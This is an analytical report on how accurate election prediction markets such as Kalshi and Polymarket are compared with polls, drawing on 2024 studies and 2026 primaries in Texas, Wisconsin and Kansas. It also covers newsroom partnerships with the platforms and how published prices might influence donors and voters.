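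The three percentages also cover different questions. Polymarket and, to a lesser extent, Kalshi listed many novelty contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt remained ahead. The dates may differ too, and an exchange looks more accurate if it is judged only on the eve of the election. The revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?* describes the 93% as PredictIt's figure on that eve and the other two as averages across all active markets.

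None of the three figures compares a price with a poll, so they don't contradict Crane and Strumpf's. A market can pass 67% of the time across thousands of odd questions and still predict the presidency better than the models do.

Clinton and Huang's stronger findings are about efficiency, or how well prices reflect available information. Identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and a rise in price one day was often followed by a fall the next, which suggests that traders overreacted. A newsroom that reports a two-cent rise as a change in the race may be reporting an overreaction. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of Harris and Trump contracts didn't add up to a dollar, though small discrepancies are normal when contracts trade in separate order books.

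Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what they compared prices with. Berg and colleagues used raw polls, Erikson and Wlezien used adjusted polls, and Clinton and Huang used a coin toss. Depending on the standard, both prices and poll-based forecasts can fall short. In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh preferred a forecast derived from stock-market options and concluded that poll-based models had underestimated Trump's chances while prediction markets tended to overestimate them.

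### Traders who don't look like voters

A common objection to election markets is that bettors are nothing like voters. In a 2024 analysis, Benzinga argued that Polymarket was sampling the wrong electorate, because twice as many men as women own cryptocurrency and men favoured Trump. After the election, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that bettors would never be a valid sample of likely voters because they are mostly young men.

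Crane and Strumpf's data confirm that the traders were unusual. On Kalshi, 86% were men, and they traded 97% of the money. Just over half of traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of voting-age citizens. But the money came disproportionately from Democratic areas, with the average dollar coming from an area where Trump won only 28% of the two-party vote.

But a market, unlike a poll, asks traders what other people will do. Someone who dislikes Trump can still profit by betting on him. Crane and Strumpf express this as a rough formula:

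error in the price ≈ *k* × *b* × gap.

The gap is the difference between the traders' politics, weighted by the money they bet, and the voters' politics. The factor *b* measures how much traders' own politics affect their view of the electorate, and *k* measures how sensitive the chance of winning is to that view. An unrepresentative group of traders does no harm if *b* is zero.

The estimate of *b* comes from how traders' bets varied with the politics of their home areas. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those in areas that were 10 points more Republican placed about 5 points more of their money on Republican candidates. Among those with more than 100 trades, who handled 93% of the money, the difference was 0.8 points and could have been due to chance.

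The results for sex and age also count against the critics. If men had bet the way men vote, they would have backed Trump more than women did. Among people who made ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republicans than women did, and among more active traders the sexes didn't differ significantly. Young voters leaned Democratic, but traders under 30 bet more heavily on Republicans than those over 45 in every group except people who made a single trade.

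Trading records support the same conclusion. People who made only one trade on the main presidential contracts paid prices implying they would win 44% of the time but won 28%. People who made more than 5,000 trades paid prices implying 52% and won 51%, so their prices were about fair, as the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts.

The market's age and sex profile probably doesn't explain why Kalshi favoured Trump, but the evidence has gaps. Researchers inferred each trader's politics from a ZIP code and each trader's sex from other information. Among people with over 100 trades, about four-fifths of the money came from those who held positions on both sides of a contract, and their bets may reveal little about their opinions. The remaining active traders showed some partisan leaning. Crane and Strumpf also concede that Kalshi's prices may have followed those on Polymarket or Betfair. If so,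 traders on those exchanges set the price, and nobody has studied them in this way.

Older markets support the argument that a narrow group can forecast well. Crane and Strumpf traced 80 people whom newspapers had named as New York bettors on the 1900 presidential election. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Yet between 1884 and 1940 the New York markets favoured the eventual winner in every presidential election but one.

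Those were large markets, where traders could make plenty of money by correcting a mistake. In a small primary market, casual traders may set the price, and they are loyal to a candidate or faction rather than a party. Nobody has measured *b* for a primary.

### What the House districts suggest about primaries

Most primary markets resemble Kalshi's House contracts more than its presidential ones. Kalshi listed the contracts for those 24 districts only six days before the election, and they drew a total of $236,000, just under $10,000 each. In 2026 most of Polymarket's congressional markets had attracted less than that by August. The House contracts' average score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A trader who bet on them using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar.

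Kalshi did better than FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. A result that bad would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times if the districts were independent, but they aren't, because prices that leaned too far towards one party would have been wrong in many districts at once. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to show whether the cause was thin trading or a bad week.

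Sethi and colleagues found that some models beat Polymarket in less visible races, which makes thin trading a more likely explanation, although this evidence comes from the same election. However, Clinton and Huang found that contracts with more trading were no more accurate than similar contracts with less. Their measure may be too crude to detect a difference, since a price that improves from 55 to 75 cents counts as accurate both before and after.

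Even if thin trading explains why prices did worse than forecasts in the November 2024 House races, polls wouldn't necessarily beat prices in a primary. Forecasters of a House general election can use each district's past votes for the two parties, even without a local poll. Primary markets are also thinly traded, but forecasters can't use those past party votes to tell which of two Democrats is more likely to win.

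A fair test would therefore convert the polling lead in each primary into a probability, using a σ chosen before the vote, and compare it with that day's market price. Primaries suit this test better than the states in a presidential election, because an upset in one party's contest for governor need not recur in another state's Senate race. The test would still need about 200 primaries, by the formula above, if the polls correctly gave the typical favourite an 85% chance and the market price implied 95%.

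## What the 2026 primaries showed

The 2026 season had plenty of contests for such a test. By August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective had counted 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races, against 464 on comparable races in 2024, though one market often covers just one candidate, so a race can have several. Most of the public argument was about a few well-known primaries, five of which are listed here.

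| Contest | Polls | Prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, US Senate, Democratic (March) | Crockett led the average until the last days | Talarico 76% a month before, 87% on election morning | Talarico won by 6.4 points |
| Texas, US Senate, Republican, first round (March) | Most had Paxton first | Traders expected Paxton to finish first | Cornyn first, then a runoff |
| Kentucky's 4th district, Republican (May) | – | Massie about 75% | Gallrein won |
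| Los Angeles mayor, top-two primary (June) | – | Pratt about 75% to advance | Pratt came third |
| Wisconsin governor, Democratic (August) | Hong 44%, Crowley 22% | Hong about 95% | Crowley won by 0.5 points |

### Texas

The Democratic primary in Texas is the strongest evidence in the traders' favor. Jasmine Crockett, a member of Congress from Dallas, led Decision Desk HQ's polling average for nearly the whole campaign, and James Talarico, a religious populist, overtook her only at the end. Traders favored him much earlier. Within a week of Crockett's entry in December, they put her chance of winning below 40% and kept it there for much of the race (Lovinger, 2026, *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*).

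ElectionCord's *How Accurate are Prediction Markets, Really?* (2026) gives Kalshi's prices three months before the vote as 44 cents for Crockett and 39 for Talarico, with a third candidate, Colin Allred, still running. A month before the vote, Talarico was at 76 cents and Crockett at 22.

Polls released in February ranged from a 6-point lead for Talarico to a 12-point lead for Crockett. A forecaster who summarized them as a 4-point Crockett lead, with a σ of 18, would have given Talarico a 41% chance. The traders gave him 76%, so his victory was 1.85 times as likely under their estimate as under the forecaster's. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now be about 65% confident in the traders, a modest increase from 50%.

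In the Republican primary, traders and pollsters mostly expected Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, to finish ahead of Senator John Cornyn in the first round and then face him in a runoff. They were right about the runoff, but Cornyn finished first, by more than 25,000 votes with 94% counted. The next morning traders still favored Paxton for the nomination, but his price was only about ten points above Cornyn's.

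Donald Trump endorsed Paxton on 19 May, a week before the runoff. The Dallas Express' *Kalshi, Polymarket Put Real-Time Odds Up Against Traditional Polling* (2026) reports that by 24 May, Paxton traded at about 96 cents on both Kalshi and Polymarket. A University of Houston survey of 1,200 likely voters, finished before the endorsement, had him 3 points ahead, while the latest poll, from SoCal Strategies, had him 22 points ahead. With a σ of 12, a 3-point lead means a 60% chance of winning and a 22-point lead means 97%. Traders had evidently disregarded the older poll, which made sense if the endorsement had changed the race. Grigera Naón does not include this runoff among the elections the markets mispriced.

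### Two favourites at 75 cents

Grigera Naón includes Kentucky and Los Angeles. Representative Thomas Massie had about a 75% chance of renomination on Kalshi and lost to Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had backed. The market price for Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality, to reach the second round in Los Angeles was about the same.

A 75% favourite should lose one time in four, so neither result is remarkable. Grigera Naón gives no polls for either race, so the two losses can't show whether traders did better or worse than someone reading the polls.

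A common defence of prediction markets is that they tend to be more accurate when there is more trading. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an early champion of the markets, made this argument to Lovinger. Massie's Kentucky primary was in one of the most heavily traded districts in the country. One loss by a 75% favourite can't refute Hanson, but heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Joshua Clinton, whose study of 2024 contracts found no benefit from volume, offered a reason. Traders often have little information, he told Lovinger, "so it's just aggregating vibes."

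### Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor was the biggest miss, and the field changed four times in its last five weeks. David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, dropped out on 8 July and endorsed the lieutenant governor, Sara Rodriguez. She suspended her campaign on 17 July, and Crowley returned the next day with Governor Tony Evers's endorsement, according to the timeline in FOX6's *Marquette poll*. Mandela Barnes left on 30 July. His name and Rodriguez's stayed on the ballot, and at least one man had already voted for Rodriguez by post, according to PBS's *After Michigan, Democrats’ next battleground over the party’s future shifts to Wisconsin*.

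The best polling figures for the final weeks come from the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds expanded support for Hong in Democratic primary* (2026) and from State Navigate's *Wisconsin 2026 Democratic Primaries* (2026) and July survey. This excludes Median Strategies' poll, which was invented.

| Poll | Dates | Hong | Crowley | Barnes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette, first answers | 22–27 July | 38% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
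| Marquette, with leaners | 22–27 July | 46% | 11% | 21% | 14% |
| State Navigate, with leaners | 23–26 July | 44% | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| State Navigate | 3–6 August | 44% | 22% | withdrawn | 9% |
| **Result** | 11 August | 39.3% | 39.8% | – | – |

Marquette interviewed 407 people. The margin of error on Crowley's 7% was about 3 points after allowing for weighting, so sampling error can't account for a rise to 40%.

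Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, attributes this to late deciders. His poll had Hong's share nearly right, and Crowley gained almost all the rest. It also found that 67% of Democratic primary voters hadn't heard enough about Crowley to have an opinion of him, so he had room to gain support. But the poll's 38% for Hong matches her result only if almost none of the undecided voters chose her, and 22% of them had said they leaned toward her. With those leaners included, the poll overstated her share by 7 points. Either the leaners changed their minds or too many of her supporters answered the poll.

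State Navigate's August poll is harder to explain by late decisions alone. Besides the 9% who were undecided, 6% still supported candidates who had dropped out (Clement, 2026, *Wisconsin surprise raises big questions about polls and Dem voters*). If both groups had gone entirely to Crowley, he would still have trailed Hong by 44% to 37%. State Navigate had also interviewed 539 of the poll's 1,473 respondents in July. Re-interviewing the same people shows changes of mind more clearly, but it carries any bias in the first sample into the next one.

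After the miss in Michigan, State Navigate had changed its weights to favour Crowley, but its polling still didn't show him ahead. Chaz Nuttycombe, who runs the group, concluded that "one candidate's voters wanted to answer polls." Morris analysed the failure for State Navigate and gave three causes, which *Murphy’s Law* (Murphy, 2026) quotes. The electorate was older and more moderate than pollsters had assumed, many voters moved to Crowley late, and the older and moderate people who took the poll liked Hong more than the older and moderate people who voted.

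The one public hint of the result was a memo from Crowley's campaign, *Crowley Surging as Democratic Primary Reaches Final Days* (Randolph, 2026), which reported that Crowley led Hong head to head in an internal poll. He led only after the pollster had told respondents about both candidates and the campaign had recalculated the results for the older electorates of 2018 and 2022. Readers had good reason to discount a lead that needed both adjustments, especially since the campaign's latest poll had otherwise shown Hong 19 points ahead, according to Talking Points Memo.

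Traders also favored Hong, who was at about 95 cents on Kalshi and 96 on Polymarket on election day, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley Upsets Hong* (2026). Once the count began, the prices swung back and forth between Hong and Crowley. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo took the swings as a sign that traders had been relying on the polls and had nothing to replace them with. But prices should swing in a race that ends within half a point and depends on late absentee ballots from Milwaukee. The prices before the count are better evidence for his argument, because they favored Hong about as strongly as the polls did and gave no sign that traders knew anything more.

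Polymarket deleted a post that had advertised Hong's 96% chance. Kalshi's founders defended the forecast. Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%", and Tarek Mansour, the chief executive, pointed out that an underdog facing a 95% favourite still has about one chance in 20 of winning.

### What one upset proves

The founders' arithmetic is right. If 20 candidates each have a true 95% chance of winning and their races are independent, the probability that all 20 win is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is a 64% chance that at least one loses.

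A critic might answer that Hong's true chance was 90%, as her lead in the last polls implied with a σ of 18. The expected number of upsets among 20 such favourites differs between the two possibilities.

| Upsets among 20 favourites | If each has a 95% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 38% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 61% |

Exactly one upset among the 20 favourites is more likely if the prices were right than if they were 5 points too high. Hong's loss alone is twice as likely if the true chance of winning was 90% rather than 95%, but the wins by the other 19 favourites are together more than twice as likely if the prices were right.

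It would take about 180 independent races to settle the question. Over 180 races, candidates with a 95% chance suffer nine upsets on average, and candidates with a 90% chance suffer 18. Suppose a critic agrees in advance to call the prices overconfident if there are 15 or more. That rule condemns accurate prices less than 5% of the time and catches overconfident ones about 80% of the time. The number comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates,

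*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 184,

where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the chance of catching a real error. Larger errors show up sooner. If candidates priced at 95 cents really had an 80% chance, about 25 races would be enough.

The founders' defence also assumes that errors in different races are independent. Michigan and Wisconsin voted a week apart, and both polls and prices overestimated the progressive candidate in each state. When races share errors, upsets come in clusters, and each race adds less evidence. If the races came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes in each group, a critic would need about 340 races instead of 180.

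Vote margins provide more evidence than a list of winners. In Michigan, El-Sayed's price and his lead in Emerson's last poll together implied a σ of about 8, and the poll then missed the lead by 14 points. A miss that large should happen about 8% of the time if σ is 8, but 44% if it is 18. Traders favored the winner in Michigan, but the margin suggests they were too confident there as well as in Wisconsin. In Wisconsin, Hong's price and her 22-point lead in State Navigate's August poll implied a σ of about 13. A miss as large as the one there should happen about 9% of the time if σ is 13, compared with 21% if it is 18. These calculations probably make the traders look worse than a random pair of primaries would, because they assume that traders had only the polls to go on and because both races are famous for how badly the polls missed.

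### Choosing the examples afterwards

Any list of memorable races has the same problem, because the outcomes determine which races go on it, so its average score doesn't measure how accurate primary markets are in general. The markets' average Brier score for the Massie, Pratt and Hong races is 0.68, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It is just as easy to pick three successes. Talarico won with the market at 87%, and Peggy Flanagan won Minnesota's Democratic Senate primary with the market at 72%. In South Carolina's Republican Senate runoff, Darline Graham was at 56% on Kalshi when polls closed, and NOTUS reports that she won. The average score for those three races is 0.10.

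DeFi Rate ran a "Miss Again" headline about Wisconsin, then called Minnesota a strong recovery in *Prediction Markets Nail Minnesota Primaries, Backing Flanagan And Tafoya*. Even if a market's probabilities are accurate, some of its favorites should lose, so we should expect both kinds of headline.

Murphy pointed out in August that a Wisconsin poll from Wedgewood, a firm he already distrusted, had been more accurate than the surveys by Marquette and State Navigate. In October, after an inquiry by FiftyPlusOne, Wedgewood admitted to inventing its data. A single accurate result is therefore poor evidence of a good method, since invented numbers can be closer to the outcome than the polls of two serious firms.

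Counting every race avoids this kind of selection, but the favourite's win rate can still mislead, because most general elections for Congress are not competitive. After the November midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the market favourite had won in 98% of races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). If 400 of 470 seats were certain, someone who tossed a coin for the other 70 would still be right in about 93% of races. To judge the 98% figure, a reader needs to know the favourites' average price. If it was 98 cents, prices matched the results, but if it was 90 cents, traders were too cautious.

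### The whole set of primaries

In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias compared prices in every primary market on Kalshi and Polymarket with how often the candidates won, using AI-written code to download the records. Candidates priced at around 75% won about 75% of the time, and the main exception was a small bias towards long shots. The Washington Post reached much the same conclusion in an analysis of 2,000 primary markets, which Kalshi's spokeswoman cited to NOTUS.

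These are the most relevant results for primaries because they include little-noticed contests as well as famous ones. They count against the view that the misses in Wisconsin and Kentucky revealed a general failure.

They are less precise than they look. With 100 independent contracts priced near 75 cents, the margin of error on the share that win is 8.5 points, so the result would be consistent with a true rate of about 67% to 83%. The contracts also aren't independent. If each candidate has a separate contract and a typical primary has five candidates, 2,000 markets cover only 400 contests. A contest listed on both exchanges has two prices but only one result, and the prices may differ. Before the Republican runoff for Texas attorney general, Mayes Middleton stood at 85% on Polymarket and 78% on Kalshi.

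The timing of the price also matters. Talarico's price was 39% three months before the vote, 76% one month before and 95% when the polls closed, so he could count as an outsider, a favourite or a near-certainty depending on the date chosen.

Kalshi's own study is much larger. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that it covers 2.24 million resolved markets, from the exchange's launch in 2021 to the middle of 2026. The average Brier score was 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) adds that prices were most accurate for elections and economic indicators, and less accurate for sports and bets on what Trump would say. Kalshi's employees carried out the study, but the data are public, so outsiders can check it.

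Kalshi released the study on 6 August, five days before the Wisconsin primary. The study averages over 2.24 million markets, so one loss by a 95% favourite makes no visible difference to the result. For the same reason, the average is weak evidence about a few hundred primaries.

Low Brier scores are also easy to get in a crowded field. Take a primary with eight candidates, two of whom are level while the other six have no chance. A market that prices the two at 50 cents and the rest at zero has no idea who will win. Its average score over the eight contracts is still

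(0.25 + 0.25 + 6 × 0) / 8 ≈ 0.06,

which is better than Kalshi's overall average three months out. The six hopeless candidates supply most of the apparent skill. Scoring only the favourite in each race would give 0.25, the same as a coin toss.

### Why good calibration can add nothing to the polls

Yglesias found the prices useful as a measure of conventional wisdom but doubted they contained much more. He wrote that good calibration in American elections is hard to distinguish from "assuming the polls are correct is a good betting strategy."

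Traders can get calibrated prices from the polls alone. In the Senate and governor primaries that 50+1 studied, the poll leader won 80% of the time when the top two candidates were within 10 points of each other. A trader who knew only that could price every such leader at 80 cents. If the pattern held, 80% of them would win and the prices would look perfectly calibrated, even though the trader had contributed only a rule for reading polls.

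Traders who could also tell which leading candidates were vulnerable would be no better calibrated, but they would earn a better Brier score, as Ben did against Ann in the earlier example of 20 primaries. All of the improvement would come from information that was not in the polls, and a calibration chart would not show it.

To learn what traders add to polls, a researcher has to look at races where the price differs from a probability based on the polls. The Democratic primaries in Texas and Minnesota were two such races. In Minnesota, Flanagan traded at 72% despite a late SurveyUSA poll that had Angie Craig ahead by 42% to 40%. The traders' candidate won both primaries. If the polls were right and each candidate had a 45% chance, both would still have won about 20% of the time. People also remember these races because the traders were right. In Wisconsin and Michigan, the prices and polls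 agreed, so those contests provide little evidence about what traders add, except that traders did not correct the pollsters' error.

The New York Times made a more direct comparison for the November midterms. It found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts became stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Polls go stale faster in a primary, so one might expect prices to help even more in its last days. In Wisconsin, State Navigate's final poll ended five days before the vote, while Evers was touring the state with Crowley. Hong's price was still about 95 cents on election day.

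## How news outlets and campaigns use prices where polls are scarce

Wisconsin had at least several polls, although the last ones were out of date by election day. Kansas, which held its primary a week earlier, on 4 August 2026, had very few. That day the news site Kansas Reflector reported market prices instead, because "traditional polling has been quiet".

### Prices in place of polls in Kansas

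The Kansas Press Association's *Prediction markets offer insight into Kansas primary races* (2026), a reprint of the story, reports that people had staked almost $800,000 on the state's primaries at Kalshi and Polymarket, more than four-fifths of it on three nominations. A contract on a constitutional amendment that would have changed how Kansas chooses its Supreme Court justices had drawn $205. The vote shares below come from the Kansas Secretary of State's *2026 Primary Election Official Vote Totals* (2026).

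| Contest | Outcome priced | Price | Vote share | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, Republican | Ty Masterson wins | over 95 cents | 43.2% | 22.4% |
| Governor, Democratic | Cindy Holscher wins | about 90 cents | 48.8% | 38.7% |
| US Senate, Democratic | Adam Hamilton wins | over 96 cents | 34.6% | 14.2% |
| Constitutional amendment | Amendment passes | 48 cents | 38.6% | 61.4% against |

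In all three races, the traders' favourite won the nomination. This is mild evidence that the prices were accurate. The chance of all three favourites winning was 82% if the prices were right, and still 51% if each favourite had only an 80% chance.

None of the three won a majority. Hamilton beat ten opponents with 35% of the vote, so a reader who mistook his price for his vote share would have been off by about 60 points.

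The story's wording encouraged that mistake. It called the prices "a glimpse into voter behavior", though traders need not be voters, and said the odds had the amendment failing "by a slim margin". The amendment lost by 23 points. A price of 48 cents means that traders thought the amendment about as likely to pass as to fail, not that they expected a close vote. With $205 staked, there may have been only a handful of traders. The story also cited a Vanderbilt University study as evidence that markets beat polls. This was apparently the one by Cutting and colleagues, which compared Trump's chance of winning with his vote share.

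But the story reported how much money was behind the prices. It also warned that Curt Skoog, a Democratic candidate for governor, was not an option to bet on. He received 12.5% of the vote.

Kansas had only a few polls. Salina Post (2026) covered a June survey by Change Research in which 37% of potential Democratic primary voters backed Holscher and 44% had no preference yet. Coefficient's *Kansas Governor* (2026), dated 28 July, tracked the Republican primary over four weeks. Carpenter's *Poll* described a survey that Holscher's campaign paid for around the start of the year, in which 58% of respondents were undecided. If news outlets had printed the June figures next to Holscher's 90-cent price, readers would have seen that she was the favourite and that many voters had been undecided seven weeks earlier.

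Holscher won even though Governor Laura Kelly had endorsed her main rival (Carpenter, 2026, *Masterson and Holscher score wins in primary for Kansas governor*). Traders correctly expected her to win, but readers of the June poll had reason to expect the same result.

Florida's Democratic Senate primary, two weeks later, also had little polling, and traders gave Angie Nixon almost no chance. She won so easily that the Associated Press called the race when voting ended, according to NOTUS. With so few polls to check the prices against, readers could not tell that the Kansas prices were sound and the Florida price was wrong.

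### The agreements between platforms and newsrooms

The Kansas story included live Polymarket charts with links for placing trades. Larger news organisations have formal agreements with the platforms.

| News organisation | Platform | Announced | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | December 2025 | Live data for journalists, an on-screen ticker, segments by the data analyst Harry Enten |
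| CNBC | Kalshi | December 2025 | Data and a ticker in its programmes, a CNBC page on Kalshi's site |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | January 2026 | Data panels on the websites of The Wall Street Journal and sister titles, some space in print |
| Associated Press | Kalshi | by April 2026 | Vote counts and race calls, supplied to Kalshi |
| Fox | Kalshi | April 2026 | Sponsored use of data on Fox's news, business and weather channels and its streaming service |
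| CBS News | Kalshi | September 2026 | Market odds alongside CBS polls in midterm coverage |

Smaller agreements came before CNN's deal with Kalshi. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) mentions that Yahoo Finance already carried Polymarket's data and that Time and Sports Illustrated had signed with a company called Galactic.

Unlike the other agreements, which give news outlets market odds, the Associated Press agreement gives Kalshi the agency's election results. The announcement does not mention any odds for AP's own stories.

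It is unclear whether Fox will use Kalshi's data in its political coverage. Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media and FOX One* (2026) lists "political" storylines among the data's uses, but an unnamed source at Fox told Breen that the networks would not use it in political coverage (*Fox to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across Platforms, Excluding Politics*).

Axios reports that CNN does not pay for Kalshi's data. *How Kalshi infects the news* (Legum, 2026) cites press accounts that Kalshi pays CNN. CNBC owns a minority stake in Kalshi and earns a fee when a viewer becomes a customer. Neither fact appears in Kalshi's announcement (Kalshi, 2025). The companies have not published the financial terms.

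Legum counted at least 115 CNN segments built around Kalshi's odds between December and early July, and at least 22 cases in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without disclosing their commercial relationship. CNBC replied that it discloses commercial ties when they are directly relevant. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* gives examples that are hard to reconcile with that reply. A May article about traders' forecasts for the economy included the disclosure, but a very similar one in July did not.

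Popular Information also argues that networks could report Kalshi's public prices without being paid if they were newsworthy, so the money must buy more coverage than the networks would otherwise provide. Kalshi said that viewers "hear and see these disclosures" and can ignore the data, but that does not address the cases where there was no disclosure.

Legum says CNN's exclusive agreement also prevents it from reporting Polymarket's odds, so its viewers can't see when prices differ between the exchanges, as they did by 7 cents for Mayes Middleton in Texas.

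Some of this coverage has overstated what a price means. Before the Los Angeles primary, CNBC reported in a headline that traders said Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt "will advance to runoff". Pratt's price was only about 75 cents, and he did not advance. In January, when the price on Trump acquiring part of Greenland was 43%, a CNN presenter took it to mean that "a lot of people made bets". Legum found that about $24,000 of purchases had recently lifted that price from 30 to 39 cents.

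### Prices and polls on the same screen

*CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026) describes segments in which Anthony Salvanto, the network's director of elections and surveys, showed CBS polling on control of Congress alongside Kalshi's odds and explained the difference between the two. The graphic carried Kalshi's name, and CBS called the company a sponsor in its post about adding the odds.

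CNN's ticker does less to help viewers tell market odds from polls. CJR describes Enten going through poll numbers while Kalshi's odds scrolled underneath as a "36% CHANCE". A viewer who starts watching partway through has to work out which percentages are poll numbers and which are odds.

The odds in the CBS segments supplemented plentiful polling of a general election, while the Kansas story gave readers little besides the odds.

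### Complement or substitute

Kalshi says its prices complement polls. Its head of communications, Elisabeth Diana, said in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) that traders bet on what they think will happen, while poll respondents say what they want to happen. Christopher Wlezien similarly distinguishes between a device that forecasts and one that registers preferences. This difference is a good reason not to use a price in place of a missing poll, because a forecast of the winner doesn't measure what voters want.

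NOTUS reports that Kalshi has paid people to promote it on X as a possible replacement for polls. One partner, Overton News, wrote that its midterms page might be "the final nail in the coffin for traditional polling". The day after the November elections, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, boasted that the crowd had beaten "the elites". *Kalshi’s Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break." Forecasters told LoGiurato that much of the record Kalshi was advertising belonged to other people.

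Adam Carlson, the Democratic pollster, made a similar complaint to NOTUS. "Polling can exist without prediction markets," he said. "Prediction markets cannot exist without polling." His second sentence is too strong, since people bet on elections before scientific polling existed, but today's traders do rely heavily on polls.

Dustin Gouker, a gambling expert who writes the newsletter Event Horizon, thinks prices deserve a place in journalism, with caveats, according to CJR. He argues that they can renew interest in reporting and add real-time information to traditional forecasts. The second argument is stronger, as Trump's late endorsement in the Texas runoff showed.

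G. Elliott Morris rejects that use of prices. He told CJR that it was "incredibly irresponsible" to accept them uncritically as true probabilities, and that nobody has to report them at all. He also thinks election probabilities in general give people something to play with and degrade the political process, and FiftyPlusOne, the site he co-founded, was planning to give its own odds less prominence. His argument therefore applies to newsrooms' poll-based win probabilities as well as to market prices.

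Nathaniel Rakich, now managing editor of the elections site Votebeat, is less absolute. He describes prices as the conventional wisdom of people who bet on elections, but thinks journalists can cover them responsibly. If he is right about what prices measure, a reporter can legitimately write "traders expect Holscher to win," as long as the story doesn't present that as a finding about voters.

Campaign strategists mostly want information they can act on. The Democrat Steve Schale told NOTUS that traders are in no way representative of voters, but an unrepresentative group is less of a problem for a forecast than for a poll. Liz Mair, a conservative strategist, made a stronger objection when she said that people who should know better were treating odds as a substitute for polling. Odds lack the detail a campaign needs. Mandy Zhang, a Democratic digital strategist, said teams look at the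 odds as "a quick pulse check" but don't build a strategy on them.

### How a published price could change a primary

In a crowded primary, donors and voters who want to stop a front-runner need to support the same challenger, so they have to guess whom the others will choose.

Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a market price can let people coordinate on a challenger. Many may privately think Baker is the strongest challenger to Allen, but they can't coordinate until they know that others think so too. A public price gives everyone the same reference point.

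Suppose again that half of Dunn's and Ellis's supporters in the invented five-candidate race are willing to switch, this time to whichever challenger to Allen looks most viable. If they choose Baker, he rises from 16% to 26.5% and Cruz stays at 13%. If they choose Cruz, she rises to 23.5% and Baker stays at 16%. If a runoff follows, their choice could decide who faces Allen.

Baker traded at 9 cents and Cruz at 5. In most of the small congressional markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tested, $100 would have moved a price by at least 5 cents, enough to put Cruz ahead of Baker. If voters and donors believed the new price, it could become accurate. But a high price for Allen might lower her chances by persuading her opponents to unite.

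Evidence for each step is thin.

| Possible effect | What is documented | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Campaigns quote favourable odds when asking for money | That the odds bring in more money |
| Endorsements | Critics of the markets warn that candidates could use odds to win them | That any endorsement has followed a price |
| Withdrawals | Janet Mills and Mandela Barnes left their races after bad polls | That a price alone has driven anyone out |
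| Tactical voting | A Democratic adviser says it happens | How many voters do it, if any |

The donation examples come from NOTUS and concern general elections. Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, told her followers that she had "a 57% chance" according to Kalshi, and a group that supports Senate Democrats cited Kalshi's odds in a fundraising email. These examples show that campaigns expect donors to care about the odds.

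Donors are looking for guidance. Shannon Hunt-Scott, a major Democratic donor from California, told the New York Times, in the article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the summer's polling failures made her doubt whether donors had any empirical basis for their giving. She was thinking of the 2028 presidential primaries, where she expects many candidates and many polls of uneven quality. Donors will be tempted by a market price that appears to sum everything up in one number.

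Nechepurenko expects donors and party leaders to respond to prices more than ordinary voters do, but calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. He proposes an index of how much influence a price movement is likely to have. The index is high when the movement lasts, most trades go in the same direction and no small group dominates the trading. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Trump's price on Polymarket jumped 11 cents, but only 2 cents of that gain remained four hours later. After the attempt on his life in July, the price jumped by the same amount and stayed there, so the index predicts more influence for the second jump. Because the index uses only trading data, a researcher testing it would have to show that donations or endorsements followed the price. The researcher would also have to separate the price's effect from that of the event itself, since an attempted assassination affects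 donors whether or not they look at Polymarket.

Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, says in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) that attempts to manipulate "a highly liquid market with strong traders" fail because the price quickly returns to its earlier level. Few primary markets have both the liquidity and the strong traders he describes.

The best-documented effect of a published price came after the vote in Los Angeles, when Pratt lost and right-wing influencers cited the odds that had favoured him as evidence of fraud, The Straits Times reports. Some of the posts carried "paid partnership" tags. Kalshi has since told its paid partners that it will drop anyone who claims without evidence that an election result was rigged. A clear statement that a 75% favourite loses one time in four would have made the fraud claim less persuasive.

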